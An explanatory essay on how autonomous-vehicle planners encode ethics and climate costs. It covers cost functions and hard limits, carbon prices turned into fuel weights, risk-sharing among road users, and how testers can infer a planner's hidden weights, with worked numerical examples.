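In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton (2016) match cost functions and limits to two schools of moral philosophy. A cost function scores a path much as consequentialism judges an act by its results. Engineers can use limits to express the duties that an act must respect under deontology. Gerdes and Thornton conclude that a car needs both cost functions and limits.

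They would make avoiding collisions a limit. They argue that it makes little sense to weight a collision a thousand or a million times as heavily as a sharp turn of the wheel, because the car should avoid the collision however sharply it has to turn. Very large gaps between weights can also make the calculation unstable and produce erratic steering. They rank the limits, with pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then other objects. To apply this ranking, the software has to recognise what kind of thing is in front of the car, but it doesn't have to predict injuries. The drawback is that the car might cause expensive damage to spare a pedestrian a bruise, but they think society might accept that in return for a clear rule.

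They would also have the software weigh most traffic laws against other goals, as human drivers do. Waymo's cars now do this when a delivery truck blocks the lane. An automated car that always obeyed every traffic law could hold up everyone behind it.

Their simulation uses a two-lane road with a shoulder and an obstacle blocking the car's lane. The cost function penalises straying from the lane centre and abrupt steering. If both lane boundaries are hard limits, the car gets stuck behind the obstacle, and both block the lane for other traffic. If crossing a boundary only adds a penalty, the car can pass on the left or use the shoulder, whichever adds the smaller penalty. Avoiding other vehicles remains a hard limit, so the car passes on the left only when nothing is coming.

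In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) repeated this kind of test with a real vehicle at a double yellow line. She describes three possible results in New Atlas' *Should autonomous vehicles be programmed to break the law?*. The car can stop completely, pass as close to the obstacle as possible so that it barely crosses the line, or leave plenty of room around it. She says the close pass would be very uncomfortable for the passenger.

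A reporter seems to have experienced something similar in HeraldNet's *What are the 'ethics' of self-driving cars?*, where a Stanford test car faces a mock road crew beyond a double yellow line. The car "splits the difference", veering at the last moment and nearly hitting the cones.

Weighted sums can easily produce such compromises, and how a penalty grows can matter as much as its weight. Suppose the car should move over by 1.5 metres to clear an obstacle, and all of that movement is across the line. If the penalties grow with the square of the distance over the line and the square of the missing clearance, equal weights put the car 0.75 metres over, where it breaks the law and still passes too close. If the penalties grow in proportion to these distances, the car either stays in its lane or moves over fully, depending on which weight is larger.

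A limit on collisions also gives little guidance when the car can't detect whether anyone is there. *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, by Thornton, Lewis and colleagues, describes software that sets a car's acceleration at a partly hidden pedestrian crossing, based on the estimated probability that a pedestrian is crossing. The researchers tested it on a real vehicle on a closed course. Here the limit has to apply to the probability of a collision, and somebody has to decide how high that probability may be.

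### A fuel term in a planner

None of these designs includes the climate. Tian, Xia and Shi (2024), in *EMATO*, built a planner that includes fuel directly in its objective:

**J = ∫ [ wᵥ(v − v_d)² + wₐa² + w_b b² + wⱼj² + w_f(f / v) ] dt**

*v* is the speed, *v_d* the desired speed, *a* the acceleration, *b* the braking and *j* the jerk, which is how quickly the acceleration changes. In the last term, which is new, *f* is the fuel rate in millilitres per second, so *f / v* is fuel per metre, and *w_f* is its weight. A fitted formula predicts *f* from the car's speed and the acceleration its engine must supply, including the extra needed to climb hills. The planner plans five seconds ahead and took about 0.01 seconds to solve the problem on an ordinary computer processor.

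To see what the fuel term contributed, Tian and colleagues tried four sets of weights in a simulation of a truck following a lead vehicle through an official US highway test cycle.

| Items with a weight above zero | Flat road (mpg) | Rolling road (mpg) | Steep road (mpg) | Average jerk, flat road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerk | 13.37 | 12.39 | 10.02 | 0.088 |
| Jerk, acceleration and braking | 24.97 | 18.43 | 13.43 | 0.024 |
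| The same, plus fuel at a weight of 38.91 | 26.54 | 19.22 | 13.53 | 0.022 |
| Fuel alone | 26.36 | 18.72 | 13.65 | 1.271 |

Raising the fuel weight from 0 to 38.91 cut fuel use by 5.9 per cent on the flat road, 4.1 per cent on the rolling road and 0.7 per cent on the steep one. Penalising acceleration and braking, which planners often do for comfort, had already produced most of the improvement. Penalising fuel use alone produced more than fifty times as much jerk as the mixture of penalties. It also used slightly more fuel on two of the roads, perhaps because saving fuel over the next five seconds isn't always the best way to save it over the whole trip.

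The average speed was about 80 km/h in every run, because the truck had to keep up with the vehicle in front. The test therefore shows the effect of the fuel term when travel time stays about the same. It compares runs with and without the term, so it doesn't show what happens if a team doubles the term's weight.

### From a carbon price to a weight

To turn a carbon price into a weight, the team multiplies it by the carbon dioxide released per litre of fuel. At $260 a tonne, roughly EPA's central value in today's money, and 2.3 kg per litre of petrol:

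**$260 per tonne × 0.0023 tonnes per litre = $0.60 per litre**

Adding the pump price of $0.90 gives fuel a weight of $1.50 per litre. To be compared with fuel, the other items must also be in dollars. A passenger's time at $20 an hour has a weight of 0.56 cents per second, so saving a litre is worth 270 seconds of delay. Stating the weight as an exchange rate lets non-engineers argue with it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) also proposes using money as the common unit.

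A planner with these weights isn't confined to the two speeds on the motorway trip. It can work out the cheapest speed by adding the value of time to the power drawn by the car's equipment:

**v = ∛((P + T) / 2k)**

*P* is the load that the equipment puts on the engine, about 2.3 kW with a driving computer, and *k* is the drag constant, 0.39 as before. *T* is the value of a second of the passenger's time divided by the price of a litre of fuel, times the 9.6 megajoules of useful work the engine gets from a litre. At $1.50 a litre, *T* is about 36 kW, so the passenger's time affects the best speed about fifteen times as much as the equipment does.

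| Carbon price per tonne | Weight on a litre of petrol | Delay worth accepting to save a litre | Cheapest cruising speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.90 | 162 seconds | 154 km/h |
| $260 | $1.50 | 270 seconds | 131 km/h |
| $490 | $2.03 | 365 seconds | 120 km/h |
| $1,150 | $3.55 | 638 seconds | 101 km/h |

These speeds assume one passenger and constant engine efficiency. They leave out crash risk, and accounting for it would lower all of them. A hard limit at the legal maximum would override the first row, and often the second. A car that can choose any speed slows a little with each rise in the carbon price, but when it could choose only 110 or 130 km/h, the price made no difference until it reached $490.

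Converting EMATO's fuel weight to a carbon price takes another step, because its fuel term is in millilitres per metre and its comfort terms are in different units. Diesel weighs 0.85 grams per millilitre and is about 86 per cent carbon, so burning a millilitre produces about 2.7 grams of carbon dioxide. At $260 a tonne, those emissions cost 0.07 cents. Multiplying by the truck's speed of 22 metres per second gives 1.55 cents per second for each millilitre per metre. EMATO weights fuel about 4.1 times as heavily as squared acceleration, so its weights match that carbon price only if a second of accelerating at 1 metre per second squared causes about 0.4 cents' worth of discomfort. A team that accepted that figure but preferred a carbon price of $1,150 would raise the fuel weight from 38.91 to about 172, before counting the price of the diesel itself.

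Because the fuel term divides by speed, a fixed weight makes each millilitre of fuel count 38 per cent less against comfort at 130 km/h than at 80 km/h. The team would have to raise the weight as speed increases to keep the carbon price constant.

### Buying energy savings with crash risk

With a weighted sum, the planner will trade any item for any other at the set rate. Suppose the petrol car closely follows a lorry at 110 km/h, cutting its air drag by a fifth. Over 100 km that saves about 0.76 litres, worth $1.13 at the $1.50 weight. If the car has a tenth of a human driver's motorway risk, and the team values a prevented death at $13 million, its fatal crash risk over the same distance costs about 48 cents. The planner will therefore take the closer gap unless that more than triples the risk of a death.

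The estimate of how much a shorter gap raises the chance of a rare fatal crash is probably the least reliable number in the formula. If it is ten times too low, the planner will make many bad trades. An economist might say the planner's choice is right if the prices in the formula are right, but the people who might be hit have not agreed to the trade.

Trade-offs can also arise between groups of people. In *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, Wei and Wang (2023) gave a planner a term for everyone's combined risk and ran it through 2,000 simulated scenarios. Total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16 on their scale, even though harm to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, rose from 3.11 to 3.45. They suggest that the weight on the combined term may be responsible for the increase. They had also changed the software that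 predicts other road users' movements, so the weight may not be the whole explanation.

The remedy is to set a hard limit on crash risk and compare fuel use only among the paths that meet it. Crash risk should also keep its weight in the sum. Otherwise the planner would treat all paths under the limit as equally safe and accept risk up to the limit to save a little fuel.

How much energy the car can save depends on where the limit is set. In every version of EMATO, the truck had to keep a minimum distance from the vehicle in front. On the flat road, it went 7 per cent further per gallon than with a standard planner when it also had to return to a set following gap at the end of each plan. The gain was 35 per cent when that gap could vary, and 50 per cent when only a minimum and a maximum distance applied. Tian and colleagues measured speed, jerk and fuel but not crash risk, so a team would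 have to measure crash risk before choosing a looser rule.

### Priority orders that never reach the climate

If the software ranks its goals in a strict order, the climate term matters only when two paths tie on every goal ranked above it. Paths almost never tie on a continuous quantity such as crash risk. If one path has a crash risk of 2.00 in a billion and another has 2.01, the software picks the first even if it uses twice as much fuel.

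The team can create ties by counting a violation only beyond some threshold. The clearance rule in the nuTonomy tests does this by measuring how far the car falls short of a required distance, so every path with enough room scores zero and the planner moves on to the next rule. A fixed threshold avoids the circular rankings that can result from treating any two paths within a small tolerance as tied. With a tolerance, the first path may tie with the second and the second with the third, although the first is clearly safer than the third.

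Time and energy belong in the same rank with weights between them, which rulebooks allow. Ranking one above the other gives results hardly anyone wants, and thresholds don't fix this. If time ranks higher, the car drives as fast as the other rules allow, however much energy it uses. If energy ranks higher, the electric car from the earlier example drives at 42 km/h on an empty motorway, because that is its most efficient speed with the computer running.

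The ranking of rules can also leave out the climate. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. The prototype sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, traffic regulation, comfort and efficiency. The only rule in the efficiency tier concerns following distance. No rule deals directly with fuel use, although a separate penalty on acceleration probably saves some fuel.

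### Limits that leave no permitted path

Every extra hard limit makes it more likely that no path will satisfy them all. The car is still moving when this happens, so the planner must do more than report the failure. Stopping is a common fallback, but it can be dangerous in a blocked lane or in front of a lorry.

Gerdes and Thornton use slack variables, which measure how far a path breaks a limit. The planner assigns a very large penalty to any violation, so it keeps to a limit as long as some path satisfies it. When no path satisfies every limit, the planner picks the one with the lowest total penalty, so the relative sizes of the penalties determine which limit it breaks. Censi and colleagues reach a similar result by never declaring an outcome impossible, since even a set of terrible outcomes contains a least bad one.

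Adding slack turns a limit partly back into a penalty, and the form of the penalty determines how firmly the limit holds. Suppose a path gains 100 points for each metre of intrusion into a forbidden zone. If the penalty is 1,000 times the square of the intrusion in metres, the highest-scoring path intrudes by 5 cm. Raising the penalty shrinks that distance but never brings it to zero. If the penalty is instead 1,000 points per metre, the highest-scoring path stays out of the zone.

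The Torc prototype uses squared penalties because they made the calculation more reliable. Only the physical bounds on acceleration, steering and speed are absolute. The software can break any other rule at a penalty, including collision avoidance. Hajieghrary and colleagues say their weights push violations towards the lower tiers but don't guarantee a strict order. In 150 simulated scenes from recorded traffic, the prototype's average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was within 0.04 percentage points of the recorded human drivers'. It did worse than the drivers on some rules, including the speed limit, where its compliance was 2.3 points lower.

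Ten times a second, the prototype also records how far it has broken each rule. Every planner that allows slack in its limits ought to give engineers this information.

### Planners that learn from people or rewards

A planner that learns from human drivers copies their habits, and no one explicitly sets a weight for fuel or anything else. Hajieghrary and colleagues note that learned planners cope well with large amounts of data, but that it is difficult to see how they handle particular rules, which makes them hard to audit.

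Scoring planners can also reinforce human habits, because some tests give marks for staying close to the recorded person's path. On the two such measures in the Torc study, the prototype scored 10.1 points below the recorded drivers, though it almost matched them on safety and traffic rules. Hajieghrary and colleagues object that such tests equate driving like the recorded human with driving well. A car that cruised more slowly to save fuel could also lose marks. A team that wants such a car should score resemblance to human driving separately or leave it out.

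Training driving software by reward requires weights again, but designers often choose the rewards badly. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that trained driving software this way. At least 13 rewarded or penalised ways of driving, such as staying near the lane centre or changing lanes, instead of results. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues also warn that a reward function gives no weight to anything it omits, and they list fuel use, pollution and the climate among the things that driving affects.

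Recent research planners such as *CLOVER* still leave out energy use, but this is fairly easy to fix because they score many candidate paths. Even if a neural network proposed the paths, the team can first reject those that exceed a crash-risk limit, then include predicted fuel use when scoring the rest. This works only if the network proposes some economical paths, which it may not do if every recorded driver accelerated hard.

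An end-to-end network has no separate scoring step, so the team has to change the training data or the reward and then check how the car drives.

### Finding the weight behind the behaviour

When a planner has no visible weight, a tester can estimate one from the point at which the car switches from one choice to another. Knox and colleagues use such indifference points to check how much crash risk a reward function allows. Suppose a function gives 1 point per kilometre driven, deducts 100 for a collision and gives nothing for staying parked. Driving then scores higher than parking if the car averages more than 100 km between collisions. Human drivers typically go hundreds of thousands of kilometres between police-reported crashes, so the penalty is far too small. Knox and colleagues report that most, and often all, of the published functions they examined failed this check and two others.

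The same method works on a car whose formula nobody can read. In the earlier example of the slow lorry, passing gently cost 2 seconds and 3 units of energy, while staying behind used only 1 unit. The tester runs that scene in simulation many times, changing only the lorry's speed and therefore the delay from staying behind. Suppose the car passes whenever the delay would be more than 5 seconds and stays behind whenever it would be less. At 5 seconds the two options must be equally good:

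**energy weight / time weight = extra delay / energy saved = (5 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 1.5 seconds per unit**

The method gives only the ratio of the two weights, which is all that affects the choice. If time keeps its weight of 2 from the original example, energy would have a weight of 3.

The ratio is misleading if the options differ in some other way. Passing also involves changing lanes, so a car that avoids lane changes for safety would appear to weight energy heavily. Comparing a brisk pass with a gentle one removes most of that difference. If a learned planner behaves inconsistently near the switching point, the tester can run each scene repeatedly and look for the delay at which the car passes half the time. If different scenes give very different ratios, the planner has no single weight, and a regulator shouldn't accept one number to describe it.

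Simulated traffic can also distort test results. Hajieghrary and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which planners scored lower, and sometimes changed rank, when the simulated drivers around them reacted more realistically. The tester should therefore repeat some runs on a track.

Cruising speed is a particularly poor guide to the weight that driving software puts on climate harm. According to the table of cheapest speeds, a petrol car that cruises at 120 km/h has an implied carbon price of $490. But if its software learned from people who kept to 120 because they feared a crash or a fine, those people may not have considered the climate at all. A better test changes something that affects only emissions. For example, a tester can raise the grid emissions figure given to an electric car's software from 50 to 800 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, while keeping the price of electricity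 the same. If the software can't use that figure, or the car drives exactly as before, the implied carbon price is zero.

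## Sharing crash risk among road users

By changing its position on the road, a car can make one person safer and another less safe, even if it hits neither. In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) describes a self-driving car with a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving away from the lorry protects the car's occupant but endangers the cyclist.

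In an invented example, a car catches up with a cyclist on a two-lane road as another car comes the other way. If the car passes close to the cyclist, it has a 30 in a billion chance of hitting him and no chance of hitting the oncoming car. If it passes wide, near the centre line, it has a 5 in a billion chance of hitting the cyclist and a 12 in a billion chance of hitting the oncoming car. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harm from a collision with the cyclist is 0.4 for him and almost nothing for the car's passenger. The harm from a head-on crash is 0.5 for the one person in each car. Multiplying probability by harm gives each person's risk, in billionths.

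| | Pass close | Pass wide |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 2 |
| Car's passenger | 0 | 6 |
| Oncoming driver | 0 | 6 |

Nearly every pass ends without a crash, whether the car passes close or wide. But if each of Waymo's 500,000 weekly trips included ten such passes, passing close would lead to about eight collisions with cyclists a year, while passing wide would lead to about one, plus three head-on crashes.

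Which position is better depends on the principle.

| Principle | Pass close | Pass wide | Position selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least risk to the passenger | 0 | 6 | Close |
| Least total risk | 12 | 14 | Close |
| Smallest average difference between two people's risks | 8 | 2.7 | Wide |
| Lowest risk for the person most at risk | 12 | 6 | Wide |
| Least severe worst injury, however unlikely | 0.4 | 0.5 | Close |

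The last two rows are both ways of protecting the worst off. The cyclist runs the highest risk, which favours passing wide. But a head-on crash causes the worst injury, so if its probability is ignored, passing close is better.

Berkey starts from equal risk for everyone but lets minimizing total harm override it. He expects the two to conflict rarely in the long run, because people don't know in advance which vehicle they will be in when something goes wrong. This reasoning works for drivers and passengers, who often change places. But someone who only cycles is never in the car, so a small disadvantage each time a car passes adds up. Berkey also suggests that vehicle occupants should bear more of the risk than cyclists and pedestrians, who put others in little danger.

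### Goodall's case for risk management

Goodall draws on research about "inevitable collision states", in which a robot will hit something whatever it does next. A car can't be sure of avoiding these states because nobody can fully predict other drivers, pedestrians or animals, so its planner has to work with probabilities.

Goodall later argued that risk management suits this problem better than dilemmas do. For example, a car might estimate a 90 per cent chance that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, a 70 per cent chance that, if so, she will step out, and a 98 per cent chance that its blind spot is clear. Staying in lane then means a 63 per cent chance of a person in the road, while moving over means a 2 per cent chance of a vehicle alongside. The choice also depends on how bad each collision would be and how likely the car is to avoid it.

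The method always recommends an action, and investigators can read the calculation after a crash. Goodall thinks ranked duties like Gerdes and Thornton's can go wrong. A car with a strict duty to avoid other vehicles might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of avoiding a collision, even though braking would have made the collision minor.

He also recognizes that risk management can be unfair. He cites a 2014 patent for a car that shifts within its lane, away from a large truck and towards a small car. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes without having been consulted. Similarly, a car that leaves longer gaps behind heavy vehicles might hit small, cheap cars more often, so poorer people would bear more of the risk.

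Koopman and Widen, in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that a technology can lower total risk while transferring some of it to new people. Being safer than a human driver on average is therefore not enough. Risk can also be transferred to a car's own passengers. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, asks when a car should expose them to a small risk to spare others an equal or greater one.

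### A planner that scores everyone's risk

The most detailed attempt to build these principles into a planner comes from the Technical University of Munich. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023, describes an open-source algorithm that repeats four steps.

1. Generate many possible paths, and estimate the risk to each road user from each path.
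2. Sort the paths into four levels of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk.
3. Score the paths in the highest level that contains any.
4. Follow the path with the lowest cost, then plan again at the next time step.

To estimate collision probability, a neural network predicts each road user's most likely movement and a spread of positions around it. The planner combines this with the shapes of the vehicles. To estimate harm, it first calculates how abruptly a collision would change each party's speed:

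**Δv_A = [m_B / (m_A + m_B)] × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)**

The square root gives the relative speed of A and B at impact, where *α* is the angle between their directions. The fraction gives A's share of the change in speed, which is larger when B is heavier. If a 1.8-tonne car travelling at 50 km/h hits the back of a cyclist travelling at 20 km/h, their relative speed is 30 km/h. The cyclist and bicycle, with a combined mass of 90 kg, change speed by about 29 km/h and the car by just over 1 km/h. If two such cars crash head-on at 50 km/h each, both change speed by 50 km/h.

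A second formula turns this into harm between 0 and 1:

**H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))**

The *c* terms come from US crash records and reflect speed change and the part of the vehicle hit. The researchers fitted them separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. *H* tracks the probability of an injury that doctors would rate as serious or worse. The model leaves out property damage, age and sex, and it doesn't rank death against lifelong disability.

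Geisslinger and colleagues define the risk a path poses to a person as the highest value of collision probability times harm at any moment along it. They don't add up the values from each moment because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments aren't independent. One drawback is that a car travelling beside a cyclist for four seconds gets the same score as one that passes in one second, if their worst moments are equally dangerous.

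The planner applies the maximum acceptable risk before it scores any path. Suppose a team sets the limit at 10 in a billion for each person. In the earlier example, passing close exposes the cyclist to a risk of 12 in a billion, so the car passes wide, even if passing close would score better. If the team sets the limit at 5, neither pass is valid and the car waits behind the cyclist. With a limit of zero, the car could not move at all. When no valid path exists, the planner drops comfort and travel time from the cost function and scores paths on risk alone.

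### The formula for each principle

For valid paths, the planner adds the costs of risk, comfort and travel time. The risk cost is itself a weighted sum:

**J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R**

- Least total risk: **J_B = ΣRᵢ / n**, the average risk to the *n* road users.
- Equality: **J_E = Σ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / number of pairs**, the average difference between two people's risks.
- Protection of the worst off: **J_M = (highest H)^γ**, the worst injury the path could cause, with *γ* at least 1.
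- Responsibility: **J_R = ΣrᵢRᵢ**, a deduction for people who are responsible for the danger, with each *r* from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

The worst-off term ignores probability, so it can be far larger than the others. In the cyclist example, average risk and equality together favour passing wide by about 5 billionths. With *γ* at 1, the worst-off term favours passing close by 0.1, about 20 million times as much. Geisslinger and colleagues include *γ* to offset this, because raising a number below 1 to a higher power shrinks it. Even so, weighting all three principles equally doesn't give them equal influence, and the car in the example passes close until *γ* reaches 28.

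A person can be responsible for a collision because they broke a traffic rule, drove a heavy vehicle that brings more danger into traffic, or had more room to avoid the collision, like a driver who runs into the car in front. For rule-breaking, the software calculates the area each person could physically and legally reach in the next few seconds. It counts a person as responsible if a collision is possible only outside that area.

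Even a small deduction can change the choice. With an *r* of 0.2 for both motor vehicles in the example, the total for passing wide falls from 14 to 11.6, below the 12 for passing close, so the least-total-risk principle then favours the cyclist.

The formula in the preprint seems to contain a mistake. It divides the total risk by the number of road users but doesn't divide the deduction. With three road users, if one person's *r* were above one third, the car's cost function would fall as that person's risk rose. Geisslinger and colleagues say the algorithm should never try to raise a responsible person's risk without benefit to anyone, so they presumably meant to divide both.

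### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner through 2,000 scenarios from a public collection, set on city streets, country roads and motorways in Europe, the United States and China. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and researchers had designed others to be dangerous. The ethical planner weighted its principles equally. A selfish planner minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard planner didn't account for risk.

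The researchers compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, because most other risks were close to zero. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, or slightly more, but exposed other people to much less. The reduction was largest for pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, and it was greater than the increase for the car. They still faced higher risks than other road users, because a collision hurts them more.

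The harm in the simulated crashes gives weaker support. It mostly followed the same pattern, but total harm to people outside the car was about the same with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk estimates and the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but the clearest gains are in risks that the planner's own model calculated. Wei and Wang's results also suggest that counting everyone's risk doesn't automatically protect vulnerable road users.

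The simulated road users also kept to fixed movements and never reacted to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test.

### Risk from the other driver's point of view

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) argues that planners calculate risk only from the autonomous car's position, so they don't account for what other road users know. For example, a car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may detect plenty of room, but the other driver is unaware of this and may be alarmed when the car cuts in.

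The planner can minimise any one of three costs. The egoistic cost covers the risk to the car, given its uncertainty about what other road users will do. The altruistic cost covers the risk to those road users, given their uncertainty about what the car will do. The collective cost is the average of the two. In each case the planner also tries to keep the car near a set route and speed.

The researchers used 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where traffic merges and 65 from recorded traffic on a US highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic planner and three times with each of the other two planners, setting other drivers' uncertainty to low, moderate or high.

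Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic planner did worst overall. It put its own car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner did.

At the T-junctions, the collective planner's car travelled about 52 metres on average, as did the egoistic planner's, while the altruistic planner's travelled as little as 46. In one merging scenario, the collective planner's car sped up into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap when they couldn't. This supports part of Waymo's claim that a predictable car can be assertive without endangering others, though only in simulation.

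These percentages measure estimated risk, not crashes. The other vehicles in the simulation didn't react to the car, so a startled driver couldn't brake or swerve. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models of how people predict an autonomous car's behavior are still at an early stage. The study shows that a planner can take other people's viewpoints into account with little disadvantage to its own car, but not how much safer those people would be.

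They are right that the Munich planner leaves out differences in how much each party knows, but wrong that it leaves out differences in how much a collision hurts each party. Its speed-change formula assigns a greater change to the lighter party, and it estimates harm separately for people with and without a vehicle around them.

### Ranking people's claims

Katherine Evans and colleagues offer an alternative called ethical valence theory in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). In this theory, everyone around the car has a moral claim on how it behaves, and these claims vary in strength, or valence. The software estimates the harm each action might do to each person, then chooses an action according to a "moral profile", which specifies how to treat conflicting claims, including those of the car's own passengers.

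In the cyclist example, a team might write a profile that protects the person with the strongest claim unless this puts a passenger in serious danger. If the cyclist has the strongest claim, the car passes wide, even though this raises total risk. Another profile could put the passenger first and have the car pass close. Evans and colleagues want a method that can express several moral positions, so that people can judge whether the resulting behaviour is acceptable. They don't try to prove that one profile is correct.

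The least-total-risk principle gives equal weight to a passenger who chose to travel by car and a cyclist who endangers almost nobody. If Berkey is right that the cyclist is owed more protection, the cyclist's claim should be stronger, and the theory lets a team say so directly. The Munich planner gets a similar result by giving drivers of heavy vehicles some responsibility.

Ranking claims also creates a danger that a team could base the ranking on age or social status. Some laws and official guidelines rule out weighing personal traits, but even without them, it would be hard to justify giving a 60-year-old a weaker claim than a 30-year-old. A ranking based on how much danger people impose on others is much easier to defend.

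### Uncertain harm and people who protect themselves

Small errors in estimated harm can change where the car goes. In the example, raising the cyclist's harm from 0.4 to 0.5 brings the total risk to 15 if the car passes close and 14.5 if it passes wide, so the least-total-risk principle now favors passing wide. Real estimates could easily be wrong by that much. Geisslinger and colleagues account only for uncertainty about other people's movements, not for errors in detecting people or controlling the car.

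Their published formulas also have no term for the number of people in a vehicle. Berkey's bus with 31 people on board would count as one road user, the same as a car with only a driver. Counting the people would be difficult, but a planner described as minimising total risk should at least treat a bus differently from a car.

Geisslinger and colleagues reply that no model will ever be completely accurate, and that developers shouldn't wait for a perfect one before including ethics in the software. That is reasonable, since a planner without a harm model still affects who is harmed. But when two paths score almost the same, developers should check whether a plausible error in the estimates would change the choice. If it would, the car could slow down and wait, if that is safe.

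More accurate harm estimates can lead a car to put better-protected road users at greater risk. Goodall imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A planner that minimises harm will hit the one with the helmet, because he is more likely to survive. This rule could make people less safe overall if motorcyclists learned about it and stopped wearing helmets.

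The Munich harm model accounts for mass but not helmets. If a 1.8-tonne car using the model has to hit another vehicle at 50 km/h, the collision changes the speed of a 2.7-tonne SUV by 20 km/h and that of a 0.9-tonne small car by 33 km/h. Based only on harm to the people in the other vehicle, the planner would select the SUV, whose owner may have bought it for safety.

A heavy car, unlike a helmet, protects its owner partly by making crashes worse for others. Berkey finds it troubling that richer people can buy safety this way. It therefore seems fair for the planner to count a vehicle's mass against it to some extent, but not a helmet against its wearer.

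### Whether fault should reduce protection

Geisslinger and colleagues offer two reasons for giving less weight to the risk faced by a person who is responsible for the danger. First, people who follow the rules should be able to rely on others to do the same. Second, the lower weight might discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of autonomous cars on the assumption that the cars will always stop.

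The second reason is weak. The principle can discourage people only if they know the car will protect them less, and a company would struggle to announce this in a way the public would accept. If the car brakes just as hard for them in practice, they have no reason to change their behaviour.

Fault is also hard for software to judge. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen, whom Geisslinger and colleagues cite, points out that moral responsibility can be complicated. A pedestrian may run into the road out of carelessness or because somebody is chasing him. Geisslinger and colleagues accept this but reply that the algorithm can use only the information it can reasonably get. They keep *r* below 1, so the risk to a person at fault still counts, and they leave the size of the deduction for future research.

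The harm model leaves out age to avoid discrimination, so without a separate exception, the responsibility principle would treat a child who runs out from behind a parked car like a careless adult. Hardly anyone thinks a seven-year-old deserves less protection for doing so. Adding age to the software would allow an exception, but would also bring in the kind of personal information the researchers wanted to exclude.

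The nuTonomy test described earlier shows another drawback: when the car ranked blame first, it hit a vehicle at higher speed. On balance, the case for reducing anyone's protection because of a mistake in the moment is weak. The argument from vehicle mass is stronger because the owner chose the heavy vehicle in advance, the software can estimate its mass without guessing at motives, and the people who benefit from the rule are usually those with the least protection.

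### Who chooses the weights

In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023), Kirchmair and Paulo criticised the Munich planner soon after it appeared. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, they objected that the planner uses some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly conflict.

The cyclist example confirms that the principles can conflict. People combine principles because no single one seems sufficient, so this isn't a fatal objection. But the weights settle the difficult cases, so a list of principles alone is little help in predicting how the car will behave. The complaint about context also has merit. Geisslinger and colleagues trace their worst-off principle to the philosopher John Rawls, who was writing about the basic institutions of a society. His concern for people with the worst prospects in life doesn't imply that a car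 should avoid the worst possible injury however unlikely it is.

Geisslinger and colleagues chose equal weights only as an example. They say that the weights and the maximum acceptable risk should come from a consensus among all road users, and that different countries, cultures or individuals might want different values. As a first step, Geisslinger later ran an experiment on participants' preferences and used the results to set the weights.

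People may be less selfish about sharing crash risk than carmakers fear. In an experiment by Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl, participants were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users. But a survey about abstract principles wouldn't be enough to set the Munich weights, because their effect depends on *γ* and on how each term is scaled. It would be better to show people how the car passes a cyclist under different settings, with the risk to each person, and ask which they would accept.

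### Including people harmed by emissions

The Munich planner counts only the road users it detects. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) also includes people whom driving affects indirectly, and society as a whole. On that view, people whom the car's emissions will harm should count too.

The climate risk from stopping a car is large enough to matter. Each time the electric car from the earlier example stops from 50 km/h and speeds up again, it causes about 25 grams of carbon dioxide emissions, ignoring the energy that braking recovers. By Bressler's figures, a billion such stops would cause between three and six deaths. At the higher figure, the risk per stop is about the same as the average US risk of a road death over three-quarters of a kilometre of driving.

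A team couldn't just add these people to the list of road users, however.

- The planner divides total risk by the number of people. If that number included ten billion people with almost no individual risk, the average would fall to practically zero, and so would the cyclist's protection compared with comfort and travel time. The planner would have to use the total.
- Any path that emits carbon dioxide might contribute to a death, so the worst possible injury would be the same on nearly every path. The worst-off term would have to take probability into account.
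- Six in a billion, shared among ten billion people, is less than one in a quintillion each. A maximum risk per person would never protect them, so the team would need a limit on the fleet's total emissions.
- The planner uses the most dangerous moment on a path, but emissions accumulate, so it would have to add them up over the whole trip.

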